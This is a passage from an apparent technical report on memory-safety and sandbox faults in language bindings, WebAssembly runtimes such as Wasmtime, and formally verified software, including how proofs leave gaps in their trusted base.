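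A third advisory, RustSec's *Missing Sync bound on PyCFunction::new_closure closures* (2026), concerns threads, which are parts of a program that can run at the same time. Rust calls data Send if it can safely move from one thread to another, and Sync if several threads can safely use it at once. PyO3 let programmers turn a piece of Rust code into a Python function if the code was Send. But several Python threads can call the same function at once, so PyO3 should have required the code to be Sync as well.

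Standard Python has a global interpreter lock, which allows only one thread to run Python code at a time. The lock made the fault harder to trigger but didn't remove it, because the Rust code could release the lock partway through a call. The fault is more dangerous in newer free-threaded versions of Python, which have no such lock. It affects PyO3 releases from 0.15.0 up to the fix in 0.29.0, so the requirement was missing long before free-threaded Python made it more important. The fix adds the requirement to the function's declaration, and Rust's compiler now rejects code that doesn't meet it.

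The Rust binding to OpenSSL, a widely used C library for encryption, let the C code rely on an unchecked number from Rust. For some steps in setting up a connection, OpenSSL provides a buffer and calls the Rust programmer's function, which fills the buffer and returns the number of bytes it wrote. NVD's *CVE-2026-41898 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the binding passed this number to OpenSSL without comparing it with the buffer's size. If the number was too large, OpenSSL could read past the end of the buffer. The title of GitLab's *CVE-2026-41898* (2026) describes the result as a leak of adjacent memory to the other party in the connection. Version 0.10.78 of the binding added the check.

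GitHub scored the fault's severity at 8.3 out of 10 (high), while Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41898* (2026) gives 5.3 (medium). The scores use different versions of the scoring system, so they aren't directly comparable. In July 2026, almost three months after the disclosure, Ubuntu still listed its package for release 26.04 as needing evaluation.

The same update fixed five vulnerabilities in all, according to *Bug#1134881*, a report to Debian, another Linux distribution (Mühlenhoff, 2026). One of the others depended on which version of OpenSSL was installed. The binding passed OpenSSL a buffer for a shared secret, along with the buffer's length. OpenSSL 3 checks that length, but for several key-exchange methods OpenSSL 1.1 ignores it and writes the whole secret, according to the advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). With X25519, for instance, it writes 32 bytes even if the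 buffer is shorter. Safe Rust code could therefore cause this overflow with the older library but not with the newer one.

### Security checks that lose their meaning

A binding or wrapper can also disable a security check while every memory access remains valid. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) examines how non-browser software checks the identity of the servers it connects to.

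A server identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that links its name to an encryption key. The connecting program must check that a trusted authority vouches for the certificate and that the certificate names the intended server. Without the second check, someone who can redirect the connection can present a valid certificate for an unrelated website and read everything the program sends.

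The researchers simulated such an attacker by redirecting each program's connections to their own server, which presented either a certificate that no authority had signed or a valid certificate for a different domain. Programs that accepted one of these included payment software from Amazon and PayPal, a bank's mobile app and several tools for managing cloud servers. The underlying encryption libraries were mostly correct, and the faults were in the software that called them, often several layers above.

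Amazon's payment library for PHP, a language for building websites, shows how this can happen. It used PHP's binding to libcurl, a C library for transferring data. In libcurl, a number controlled the name check. The default, 2, required the certificate's name to match the server, 1 required only that the certificate contain some name, and 0 turned the check off. Amazon's programmers set it to "true", evidently meaning to turn the check on, but PHP converted "true" to 1, which weakened the check.

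PayPal made the same mistake while fixing an earlier one. A previous version of its PHP library had turned off both certificate checks. The April 2012 release set both to "true", which restored the check on the authority but not on the name.

In Java, the fault passed through more layers. Java's encryption library skipped the name check if a particular field was empty. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a library for web requests, left the field empty and did not check names itself. Other developers built web-service toolkits on HttpClient, and Amazon built a library for its cloud service on such a toolkit. HttpClient's developers added a name check in version 4, but Georgiev and colleagues found that some toolkits still included version 3 several years later. A programmer using Amazon's library might not have known that it depended on HttpClient.

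The researchers called libcurl's setting "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), the maintainer of curl, replied on the project's mailing list that callers had treated a setting with three values as if it had two. He also complained that the researchers had published a paper without first sending a bug report or a suggestion. The two accounts are compatible. The programmers of Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries used the setting incorrectly, but its name and the neighbouring true-or-false setting made the error easy.

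The project changed the setting soon afterwards. According to curl's documentation, version 7.28.1 returned an error for the value 1 and left the existing setting in place. Since 7.66.0, libcurl has treated 1 the same as 2.

The first of these changes caused a new problem in PHP. PHP has a function that applies a list of libcurl settings in order and stops if one fails. With the new libcurl, it stopped at the value 1 and never applied the later settings. A user called blueness (2012) reported in *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST* that web pages were arriving with their beginnings cut off. PHP's developers responded by displaying a notice and, for newer versions of libcurl, converting "true" to 2. With older versions, PHP still passed on a 1, so the strength of the check depended on which libcurl the server had.

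In a case reported in 2025, a setting had no effect on some deployment targets. The Python library urllib3 lets a program limit how many redirects it follows when it requests a web page. Programs use this limit partly to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to contact an address it shouldn't. The library also runs under Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers and for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. OSV's *CVE-2025-50182* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that urllib3 ignored the redirect settings under Pyodide from version 2.2.0 until 2.5.0.

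An update made the limit work in Node.js. In browsers, urllib3 has no suitable way to enforce it (OSV, 2026). One of the two browser interfaces it could use offers no control over redirects, and the other does not return the response data when a program tries to control them. A developer who needs the limit therefore has to enforce it elsewhere or avoid running the program in a browser.

### Checking the assumptions at run time

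Schuermann and colleagues designed Omniglot, a framework for calling C libraries from Rust, so that programs don't have to trust the libraries' results. Its bindings declare each function with weaker types than the programmer wants. For example, a function that should return a bool is declared to return a value of unknown validity. Omniglot converts the value to a bool only if it is 0 or 1. Otherwise, the program gets an error that it can handle.

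Omniglot also confines the C library to its own region of memory. When the library returns an address, Omniglot checks that the address lies inside that region before Rust code uses it, and then checks that the data there is valid for its type.

A check is useful only as long as the data stays the same. In one Omniglot example, a Rust program checks a buffer, calls a C compression function that may alter it, and then tries to read the buffer again. Omniglot's types are designed so that any call to C invalidates earlier checks, and the program doesn't compile until the programmer adds a new check after the call. The compiler enforces this rule, so enforcing it adds no runtime overhead.

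Schuermann and colleagues measured the overhead with six C libraries. Three ran on Tock, an operating system for small devices whose core is written in Rust, and three ran on Linux. The table lists the overhead of isolating the library's memory and the overhead of Omniglot's checks separately.

| Library and purpose | System | Added by isolation | Added by Omniglot's checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
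| CryptoLib, cryptography | Tock | 0.44% | 0% |
| LittleFS, file storage | Tock | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| LwIP, networking | Tock | 52.1% | 3.4% |
| Brotli, compression | Linux | 0.6% | 0% |
| libsodium, cryptography | Linux | 3.4% | 0% |
| libpng, image decoding | Linux | 12.7% | 0.8% |

The checks add between 0 and 3.4 percent to the running time of a program that already isolates the library. For other programs, the overhead also includes the isolation itself. In the networking test, the time rose from 51.74 to 81.4 microseconds, an increase of 57 percent. That test sent a single small packet, so switching into and out of the isolated region took up much of the time, and the percentage increase is smaller for programs that do more work per call.

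How long a check takes also depends on the type of data. The compiler can remove the check on an array of 8-bit integers, because any byte is a valid one. Text takes longer, because Omniglot has to confirm that all of it is valid UTF-8. On Linux, validating 8 kilobytes of text took about 71 microseconds.

Programmers also have to change code written for ordinary Rust bindings before it runs with Omniglot, although the researchers report that they could adapt most libraries in a largely mechanical way. They argue that a careful programmer would have to make the same checks anyway. *Mind the Boundary* (2026), a conference talk, proposes a related approach that turns the assumptions in Rust's declarations into run-time checks, and reports encouraging early results.

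Omniglot can check that a bool is 0 or 1, but not that the C library computed the right answer. It would not have helped with the certificate setting in libcurl, where 1 was a valid value with an unexpected meaning. It also doesn't protect the C library from mistakes in the Rust program. With a fault like the one in the OpenSSL binding, isolation could keep the C library from reading Rust's memory, but the library might still send out data from its own memory. Omniglot doesn't address side channels either, such as timing differences that might let C code infer the contents of memory it can't read.

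Omniglot's bindings are the same on Tock and Linux, but the strength of the isolation depends on the deployment target. On Tock, Omniglot uses a hardware feature of RISC-V processors that C code can't switch off, and the researchers consider it safe to run a hostile library there. On Linux, it uses a feature of Intel-compatible processors that a hostile library can bypass through requests to the operating system. The Linux version also doesn't stop a library from running background threads, which could change data after Omniglot has checked it. Developers on Linux therefore have to inspect the library or restrict its requests to the operating system.

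## WebAssembly sandboxes across compilers and processors

Omniglot relies on the processor to isolate a C library, whereas much of WebAssembly's protection comes from checks that the compiler adds when it translates a module, WebAssembly's unit of code, into machine code. Intel and ARM processors require different compiler backends, so the sandbox around the same module depends on one backend when it runs on an Intel server and another when it runs on an ARM phone.

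### How the sandbox works

A module keeps its text, arrays and other large data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. The module's addresses are positions in this block. If the module tries to read or write beyond the end, the runtime must stop it. This is called a trap. The WebAssembly project's security page lists other operations that trap, including division by zero and calls through a function table when the types don't match.

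The format also restricts jumps. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) explains that a module can jump only to places its code designates in advance and can't run data as code. The runtime stores return addresses, which record where to continue after a function ends, outside linear memory, so the module can't overwrite them.

A module can't open a file or a network connection by itself. The host, the program that contains the runtime, has to supply functions for this, and the module can call only the functions it receives. Outside browsers, many hosts supply a standard set called WASI. According to the WASI documentation, a program without a file-system import cannot read files, even if the host process can.

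A runtime can enforce the end of linear memory by comparing every address with the memory's size before using it. A faster method works for 32-bit addresses, which can reach at most 4 GiB. The runtime reserves at least that much of the process's address space and marks the unused part as off-limits guard pages. An access to a guard page makes the processor raise a fault, which the runtime turns into a trap. Newer modules can use 64-bit addresses, which could reach far more memory than a runtime can reserve, so modules that use them need the comparison.

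The comparison has a weakness that guard pages largely avoid. Processors save time by guessing the result of a comparison and continuing before it is known. They discard the work after a wrong guess, but it can leave traces in the processor's cache. In a Spectre attack, a hostile program uses these traces to try to infer data it isn't allowed to read. Staying within bounds is a safety property in the formal sense, and a program can satisfy it in every run while still obtaining secret data this way. In a Bytecode Alliance (2024) chat, a developer of the Wasmtime runtime said that its compiled code defends against this by replacing the address with zero whenever the comparison fails, even during a wrong guess. A 32-bit memory with guard pages doesn't need this defence, because an out-of-bounds address used during a wrong guess still lands in the guard pages.

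### Protecting a program from its own bugs

Suppose a website uses an image decoder written in C and compiled to WebAssembly, and the decoder has a memory bug. One guarantee, which Lehmann and colleagues call host security, is that a malicious image can't break out of the sandbox and take over the browser. Another, which they call binary security, is that the image can't take over the decoder itself. The designers of WebAssembly had acknowledged that a buggy program could "make a mess of the data in its own memory", but a design document also concluded that WebAssembly programs didn't need some common defences.

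Lehmann and colleagues compared WebAssembly programs with native ones, meaning programs compiled directly for a processor. They found that several native defences were missing.

| Native defence | Purpose | WebAssembly in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmapped pages between regions of memory | Stop a write that runs out of one region into the next | Linear memory has no gaps |
| Read-only pages | Protect constants | The program can overwrite everything in linear memory |
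| Stack canaries | Reveal an overflow by placing a known value beside data on the stack | Compilers did not add them |
| Address randomization | Make the location of data hard to predict | The layout was fixed |

A correct compiler doesn't prevent this loss of protection. Writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour in C, so a faithful translation can still make the bug easier to exploit. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and the compiler's extra features provided the missing protection, and the program lost it when it moved to WebAssembly.

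The damage also depended on the compiler. Clang, a C compiler, placed the heap directly above the stack by default, while Rust's compiler put the program's constants there. A write that ran upward out of the stack would therefore overwrite different data in each compiler's output.

To estimate how many programs were exposed, the researchers examined modules from real web applications and a standard set of large C and C++ benchmark programs. A third of the functions used the unprotected stack in linear memory. About half could be reached through calls whose destination the program reads from linear memory, although the runtime still checks that the destination has the right type. These figures measure how often the conditions for an attack exist, not how many programs have an exploitable bug.

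Corrupted memory inside a module can also have effects outside it. A browser module might store text that the host later runs as JavaScript, or a Node.js module might have access to a function that runs operating-system commands. If a memory bug changes the JavaScript or the command, the host runs the changed version. This can happen even when all the sandbox's memory checks work, because the module only uses a function that the host gave it. Lehmann and colleagues demonstrated complete attacks on deliberately vulnerable programs in a browser, in Node.js and in a stand-alone runtime.

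Some of the limits they described have since loosened. They doubted that randomizing the memory layout would make it unpredictable enough with 32-bit addresses. Using 64-bit addresses removes that obstacle, though a compiler or runtime still has to do the randomizing. Stack canaries were slower to arrive. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) still listed them as a missing protection, and proposed finding memory bugs by adding instrumentation to finished WebAssembly programs and testing them. The component model, a newer standard for combining WebAssembly programs, also lets developers divide an application into components with separate memories, so that a bug in one library can't overwrite another library's data.

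### One module, several compilers

*Everything Old is New Again* leaves aside bugs in the runtime, which can compromise the host's security. The sandbox's security properties hold only if the runtime is implemented correctly, according to *security and correctness in wasmtime* (2022). Wasmtime, the Bytecode Alliance's runtime, has two main compilers, Cranelift (the default) and the newer Winch. Both can produce code for x86-64 processors, made by Intel and AMD, and for ARM64 processors, which are common in phones and run many servers. Each combination of compiler and processor type can have its own faults.

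In 2021, NVD's *CVE-2021-32629* described a Cranelift bug on x86-64 that could make compiled code treat a large positive number as negative. A program might then have accessed addresses up to 2 GiB before the start of its linear memory. Wasmtime's documentation describes a 2 GiB guard region in front of linear memory as protection against such bugs.

Guard pages did not stop another x86-64 fault, disclosed in 2023. The size of the guard region was based on the assumption that compiled code would calculate addresses with 33 bits, as WebAssembly's rules require, but the compiler produced code that used 35. According to GitHub's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8*, this let a program reach about 34 GiB from the start of its memory, while the default settings protected only the first 6 GiB.

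A sandbox can also fail because of the compiler that built the runtime. Wasmtime is written in Rust, and GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* records that some of its code had undefined behaviour. When developers built the same source code with Rust 1.70, which used a new version of the LLVM compiler, the compiler removed memory writes that Wasmtime needed. Wasmtime's binding for C programs also had a function that wrote four bytes where its published declaration specified one, so it could overwrite three bytes of the caller's memory.

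### The disclosure of 9 April 2026

In spring 2026, developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks using language models to search Wasmtime for faults. Their agents examined the code for different compilers and processors, then tried to reproduce each suspected fault. On 6 April, Crichton (2026) warned users in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* to expect a critical fix. Three days later, the project released four corrected versions and 12 advisories, three times as many advisories as in all of 2025.

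The search found 11 of the 12 faults, and a user found the other during ordinary work. That fault affected only version 43.0.0, and a WebAssembly program could not trigger it. The Bytecode Alliance rated two of the 11 critical, seven moderate and two low. Six were in the compilers, four in Winch and two in Cranelift.

One critical fault, CVE-2026-34971, affected Cranelift on ARM64. Compilers often merge several steps of arithmetic into one machine instruction. A faulty rule made Cranelift sometimes merge an address calculation into the instruction that reads memory, even when the merged instruction computed a different address. The bounds check used the correct address but the memory access did not, so a hostile program could pass the check and read or write the host's memory.

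According to the advisory text in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, this could happen only if the module used 64-bit memory, which Wasmtime allows by default, and the host had switched off the Spectre mitigations, which are on by default. With the mitigations on, Cranelift doesn't generate the faulty kind of memory access, so a defence against leaks through the processor's cache also happened to prevent an ordinary sandbox escape.

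Someone configuring a host could turn off that defence by accident. Wasmtime has a separate setting for signals-based traps, in which the runtime relies on the processor's fault signal to catch a bad access. Turning this setting off also turns off the Spectre mitigations. Two hosts running the same version of Wasmtime on the same ARM64 processor could therefore have different protection.

The other critical fault was in Winch, so it affected only hosts that had chosen this compiler over the default. A wrong assumption in the compiler let a program reach memory before or after its own. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) says the researchers had a working demonstration on ARM64, but that on x86-64 the fault was theoretical and might not be reachable. Docker's *CVE-2026-34987* adds that guard regions did not prevent this access.

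Neither critical fault affected Cranelift on x86-64. The Bytecode Alliance says this backend gets the most scrutiny because production systems have used it most. The backend did have a moderate fault that could cause eight extra bytes to be read if the host had disabled a particular set of processor instructions, but the program inside the sandbox could not see those bytes.

Another of the 11 faults arose between Wasmtime's compiler and its runtime. To save time, Wasmtime can reuse a block of memory for a new program after an earlier one has finished. The compiler and the runtime used different tests to decide whether the block's access permissions needed resetting. In some non-default configurations the tests gave different results, and the new program could read data that the earlier one had left behind.

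### A proof of older rules

One of Wasmtime's main forms of testing is continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for errors. Wasmtime does this through Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which doesn't offer ARM64 machines, so developers had only fuzzed some changes to the ARM64 backends by hand. The Bytecode Alliance calls this gap a significant shortcoming but does not know whether continuous fuzzing would have found these faults.

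Cranelift's rules for choosing machine instructions had also been formally verified, in work published at peer-reviewed conferences. This verification checks a mathematical model of the rules. The fault behind CVE-2026-34971 entered Wasmtime in version 32.0.0, but nobody had updated the model to include that version's changes, so the published result applied only to the earlier rules. Once the developers updated the model, the verification detected the same fault that the language models had found.

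This is good evidence that the method works for faults of this type, since it needed no hint about where to look other than the current rules. It also means a user who read "formally verified" in Wasmtime's documentation could not have known whether the claim covered their installed version. A check that runs automatically on every change would fix this, and the project said it would speed up work on one.

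### Strings between components

Components with separate memories can't share text by passing its address, so the runtime has to copy the text from one memory to the other. It may also have to convert the encoding, because one component may use UTF-8 and another UTF-16. The code that does this belongs to the host and runs outside the sandbox. Three of the April faults were in this code, and they did not depend on the processor.

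In the first bug, the runtime checked whether a UTF-16 string fit in the available space by counting its two-byte units instead of its bytes, so it could read past the end of the component's memory. In the second, the runtime did not check the address the receiving component supplied for the copied text, so a hostile component could make it write up to 4 GiB from the start of that component's memory. In the third, the runtime did not check that an address was correctly aligned for UTF-16 text, so a hostile component could make the host stop with an error.

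With default settings, the first two faults would usually have crashed the host, because the stray access would have hit guard pages or unused addresses. Hosts with smaller memory reservations and no guard pages risked corruption of their own data or another program's memory, according to vuln.today's vulnerability list, *Wasmtime*. A crash also breaches Wasmtime's guarantee. Under Wasmtime's policy, *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, an endless loop can count as a vulnerability if it occurs while a program runs, but not if it occurs during compilation.

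The faults resemble those in the PyO3 and OpenSSL bindings, where code on one side trusted a length or an address from the other. Wasmtime's developers had tested string translation, but their fuzzing only checked that valid strings arrived correctly. The Bytecode Alliance says that fuzzing with invalid strings could conceivably have found all three faults.

### Functions that lead out of the sandbox

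A program can stay within its memory and still do something the host meant to forbid, if one of the host's functions permits too much. On 21 May 2026, the Wasmtime project fixed a fault of this kind and rated its severity high. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) had announced the security notice the day before. According to the notice, the fault was in a WASI function for opening files. The function's option to truncate a file, or discard its contents, bypassed the host's restriction on writing, so a program without permission to write could destroy data.

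An earlier fault existed only on Windows, where certain file names refer to devices such as serial ports. Wasmtime blocked those names but missed alternative spellings that Windows treats the same way. A module with access to even one folder could use those spellings to reach the devices.

A host can also deliberately give sandboxed code access to functions outside the sandbox. Pyodide, the WebAssembly version of Python, lets Python code call JavaScript, and the bounds checks on linear memory don't limit what those calls can do. In a browser, the page's own restrictions still apply to them. In Node.js, JavaScript can normally read files and start other programs, so a service that runs untrusted Python code in Pyodide has to remove or confine the functions that do this.

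### After April

Along with the April fixes, the project announced that it would require every new feature in its best-supported tier to be searched for bugs with language models. It would also look for a way to fuzz ARM64 continuously and explore fuzzing that checks whether invalid programs trap as they should. The developers said this last kind of fuzzing is difficult because it has always been easier to test that valid programs behave correctly.

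In October the project disclosed two more critical faults in Cranelift, each rated 9.9 out of 10, as The Hacker News reported in *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). Both were in code generation, one of the areas on which the April search had concentrated. That search had seemed close to exhausting what it could find, because it produced fewer results after the first week and nothing new after the second.

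One fault affected every processor, including x86-64. Cranelift numbers the values in a function and stores those numbers in small fields. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), a number could be too big for its field in a sufficiently large or specially constructed function, causing the compiler to refer to the wrong value. The other fault affected only ARM64. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), if a module had a branch with more than about 256,000 possible destinations, the compiled program could jump to the wrong place. vuln.today dates this fault to 2020. Ordinary programs rarely contain code like this, so years of normal use were weak evidence about what a hostile module could do.

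The table covers six faults in Wasmtime's compilers that allowed an escape or might have.

| Disclosed | Compiler | x86-64 | ARM64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Cranelift | Affected | Not affected |
| 2023 | Cranelift | Affected | Not affected |
| April 2026 | Cranelift | Not affected | Affected in non-default settings |
| April 2026 | Winch | Possible in theory | Affected |
| October 2026 | Cranelift | Affected | Affected |
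| October 2026 | Cranelift | Not affected | Affected |

Six cases are too few to rank the processors, particularly since the number of known faults depends on where people have looked. But they do show that x86-64 is not the safe choice, although the April announcement might have suggested that it was.

Exposure depends on the Wasmtime version as well as the processor. The October fault that affected all processors was absent from version 43.0.0, which was available in April. Version 36, which the project supports for two years so that users can avoid frequent upgrades, had the fault until October. Version 24 never received a fix because its support had ended in August. ARM64 hosts that installed the April fixes remained exposed to the October ARM64 fault until they updated again.

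The risk is greatest for services that compile other people's modules. The Hacker News gives the example of Fastly, which runs customers' code with Wasmtime. However, the advisories name no affected services, and the maintainers had reported no attacks. Another Cranelift fault became public on 4 December 2026. OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) describes jump distances that could overflow at the limits of their ranges, and lists the severity as 9.8. The fix is in versions 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4 and 51.0.1.

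## Verified code and the parts a proof leaves out

The proof about Cranelift's instruction rules was valid but covered an old version of them. Even an up-to-date proof covers only part of a product. The proof's trusted base is everything else that must work for the proved property to hold. It normally includes the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do) and the proof checker, which confirms each step. It also includes the compiler, the runtime (supporting code that a language adds to every program, for instance to reserve memory), the operating system, the hardware, and the glue code that connects the proved part to disks, networks and other programs.

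### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof about its protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and simulated network and disk failures. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs.

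| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glue code and its libraries | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tool accept incorrect programs |

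Chapar was faulty even though its theorem was correct. Its algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

The gap in IronFleet's specification did no harm at the time, because the server handled repeated requests properly. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature, the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of consistency didn't require the feature. They added a comment saying so to the source code.

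One of the 11 glue-code bugs is hard to classify. A Verdi function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't model memory use, so the researchers attributed the crash to the runtime. Someone who expects verified code not to crash might call it a bug in the verified code instead.

The study covered only three prototypes, and because it focused on source code and specifications, it may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base. Still, IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, was the only system with no bugs in its glue code.

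### Random tests against a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared verified and unverified code more directly. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results of running the compiled versions. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

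"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested, including some used for safety-critical devices, silently produced wrong code for valid programs. CompCert did too, but its faults were in parts that its proof didn't cover.

By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version, despite about six years of processor time. The researchers, quoted in the 2019 blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, added that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler. The middle end is the stage that does much of the optimization. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the result is no evidence about those features, but the other compilers failed on programs with the same restrictions.

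### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and has verified parts of it. The library includes ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers.

In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same input on two ARM64 machines. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) identifies them as an Apple computer and one with an Ampere Altra processor. Some ARM64 processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a function that ML-KEM and libcrux's signature algorithm both use. For processors without it, libcrux had unverified substitute code that passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid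 signatures as the effects, and version 0.0.4 as the fix. The chief scientist of Cryspen (called "CE Labs" in Symbolic Software's posts) had introduced the bug and had tested only on newer ARM64 machines, which never ran the substitute code.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. Nine were in unverified code. In one case, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but its unverified wrapper crashed the program. In its GitHub notice, *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting this bug.

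Another bug depended on how developers built the program. hpke-rs used a 32-bit counter to number the messages in a session. After about 4.3 billion messages, a debug build would stop with an error, but a release build, the kind that users get, would restart the count from zero. Reusing a number with the same key can expose the contents of messages.

The other four faults were in specifications and proofs. ML-KEM converts each bit of a message into a number, 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665. Because of a wrong rounding constant, the specification converted them into 832 and 2,496. The program was correct, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, explains that the build settings accepted this part of the proof without checking it. The same happened with a lemma stating that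 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

Cryspen's chief scientist replied to the earlier findings on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that users must also trust the compiler and the verification tools, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the specification and proof errors the same day.

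The two sides partly mean different things by "bug in the verified code". Bhargavan's statement fits what is known about the running ML-KEM code, since *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* found no differences between libcrux and other implementations in about 10 million test runs. Kobeissi isn't neutral, because Symbolic Software later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic that the constant is wrong. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again, but this wasn't true of the modules whose proofs the default build settings skipped.

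Cryspen's tools translate Rust code into the language of its proofs, so the translation is also part of the trusted base. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of differences between the Rust code and the translated version. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan's later comment to The Register on the company's handling of the reports: "we did not do great with these advisories".

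### A memory fault beneath a verified program

Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. In 2026, ten AI agents used it to write and verify lean-zip, a compression program. One of its main theorems was that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged in both directions. It doesn't cover files that another program made or that someone has tampered with.

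*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April when its author had an AI agent test lean-zip. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find a crash in the archive reader, which no theorems covered. The reader took a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible.

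It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To reserve space for an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and could write past its end. The fault affected every version of Lean 4, even when a program's proofs were flawless. Lean (2026) fixed it on 14 April in version 4.29.1, which reports an out-of-memory error instead.

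Proof checkers have bugs too. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used another bug to make Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem.

One defence is to run several independent checkers, and the slides from Lean (2026) list at least four. The checker nanoda did not have the July bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

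### A timing leak that the compiler introduced

Cryptographic code should be constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. This is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the set of all runs, and ordinary compilation can break it.

In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, Purnal (2024) disclosed a leak in the step that converts each message bit into 0 or 1,665. Kyber's designers had used the same arithmetic for both bit values so that the running time would not reveal the bit. But with some settings, versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler replaced this arithmetic with an equivalent branch on the bit, which runs different instructions for a 0 and a 1. The difference in time was small but enough to reveal a secret key.

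The compiled program still calculated the right numbers, so a correctness theorem like CompCert's would allow the same translation.

Peter Schwabe of the Kyber team wrote a patch for the source code. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-36405* (2024), liboqs, a library that included the Kyber code, fixed the leak in version 0.10.1. Some compiler settings avoid the branch, but the liboqs maintainers warn in GitHub's *GHSA-f2v9-5498-2vpp* that relying on them may not be safe.

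A related leak, KyberSlash, also depends on the processor. Division can take longer for some numbers than for others, so compilers often replace it with multiplication. Bernstein and Bhargavan (2025) explain that gcc generally stops doing this when a developer asks for a smaller program. On 32-bit MIPS processors, one version kept the division even when optimizing for speed. The same source code can be constant-time on one deployment target and leak on another.

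Verifying the source code faster doesn't solve this problem. The AI system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verified a library in 11.4 hours, work that had taken three people five months. Its proofs cover whether the code gives correct results, but not whether it runs in constant time.

### Proofs about machine code

A proof about the machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, extended their proof to the machine code, and Trustworthy Systems notes that users no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, has proofs of correctness and constant running time for assembly code on six types of processor. No compiler can undo these properties, but they hold only if the processor behaves like the model in the proof.

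Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI to prove security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. The proof covers a smaller program built from Signal's code for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Its 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

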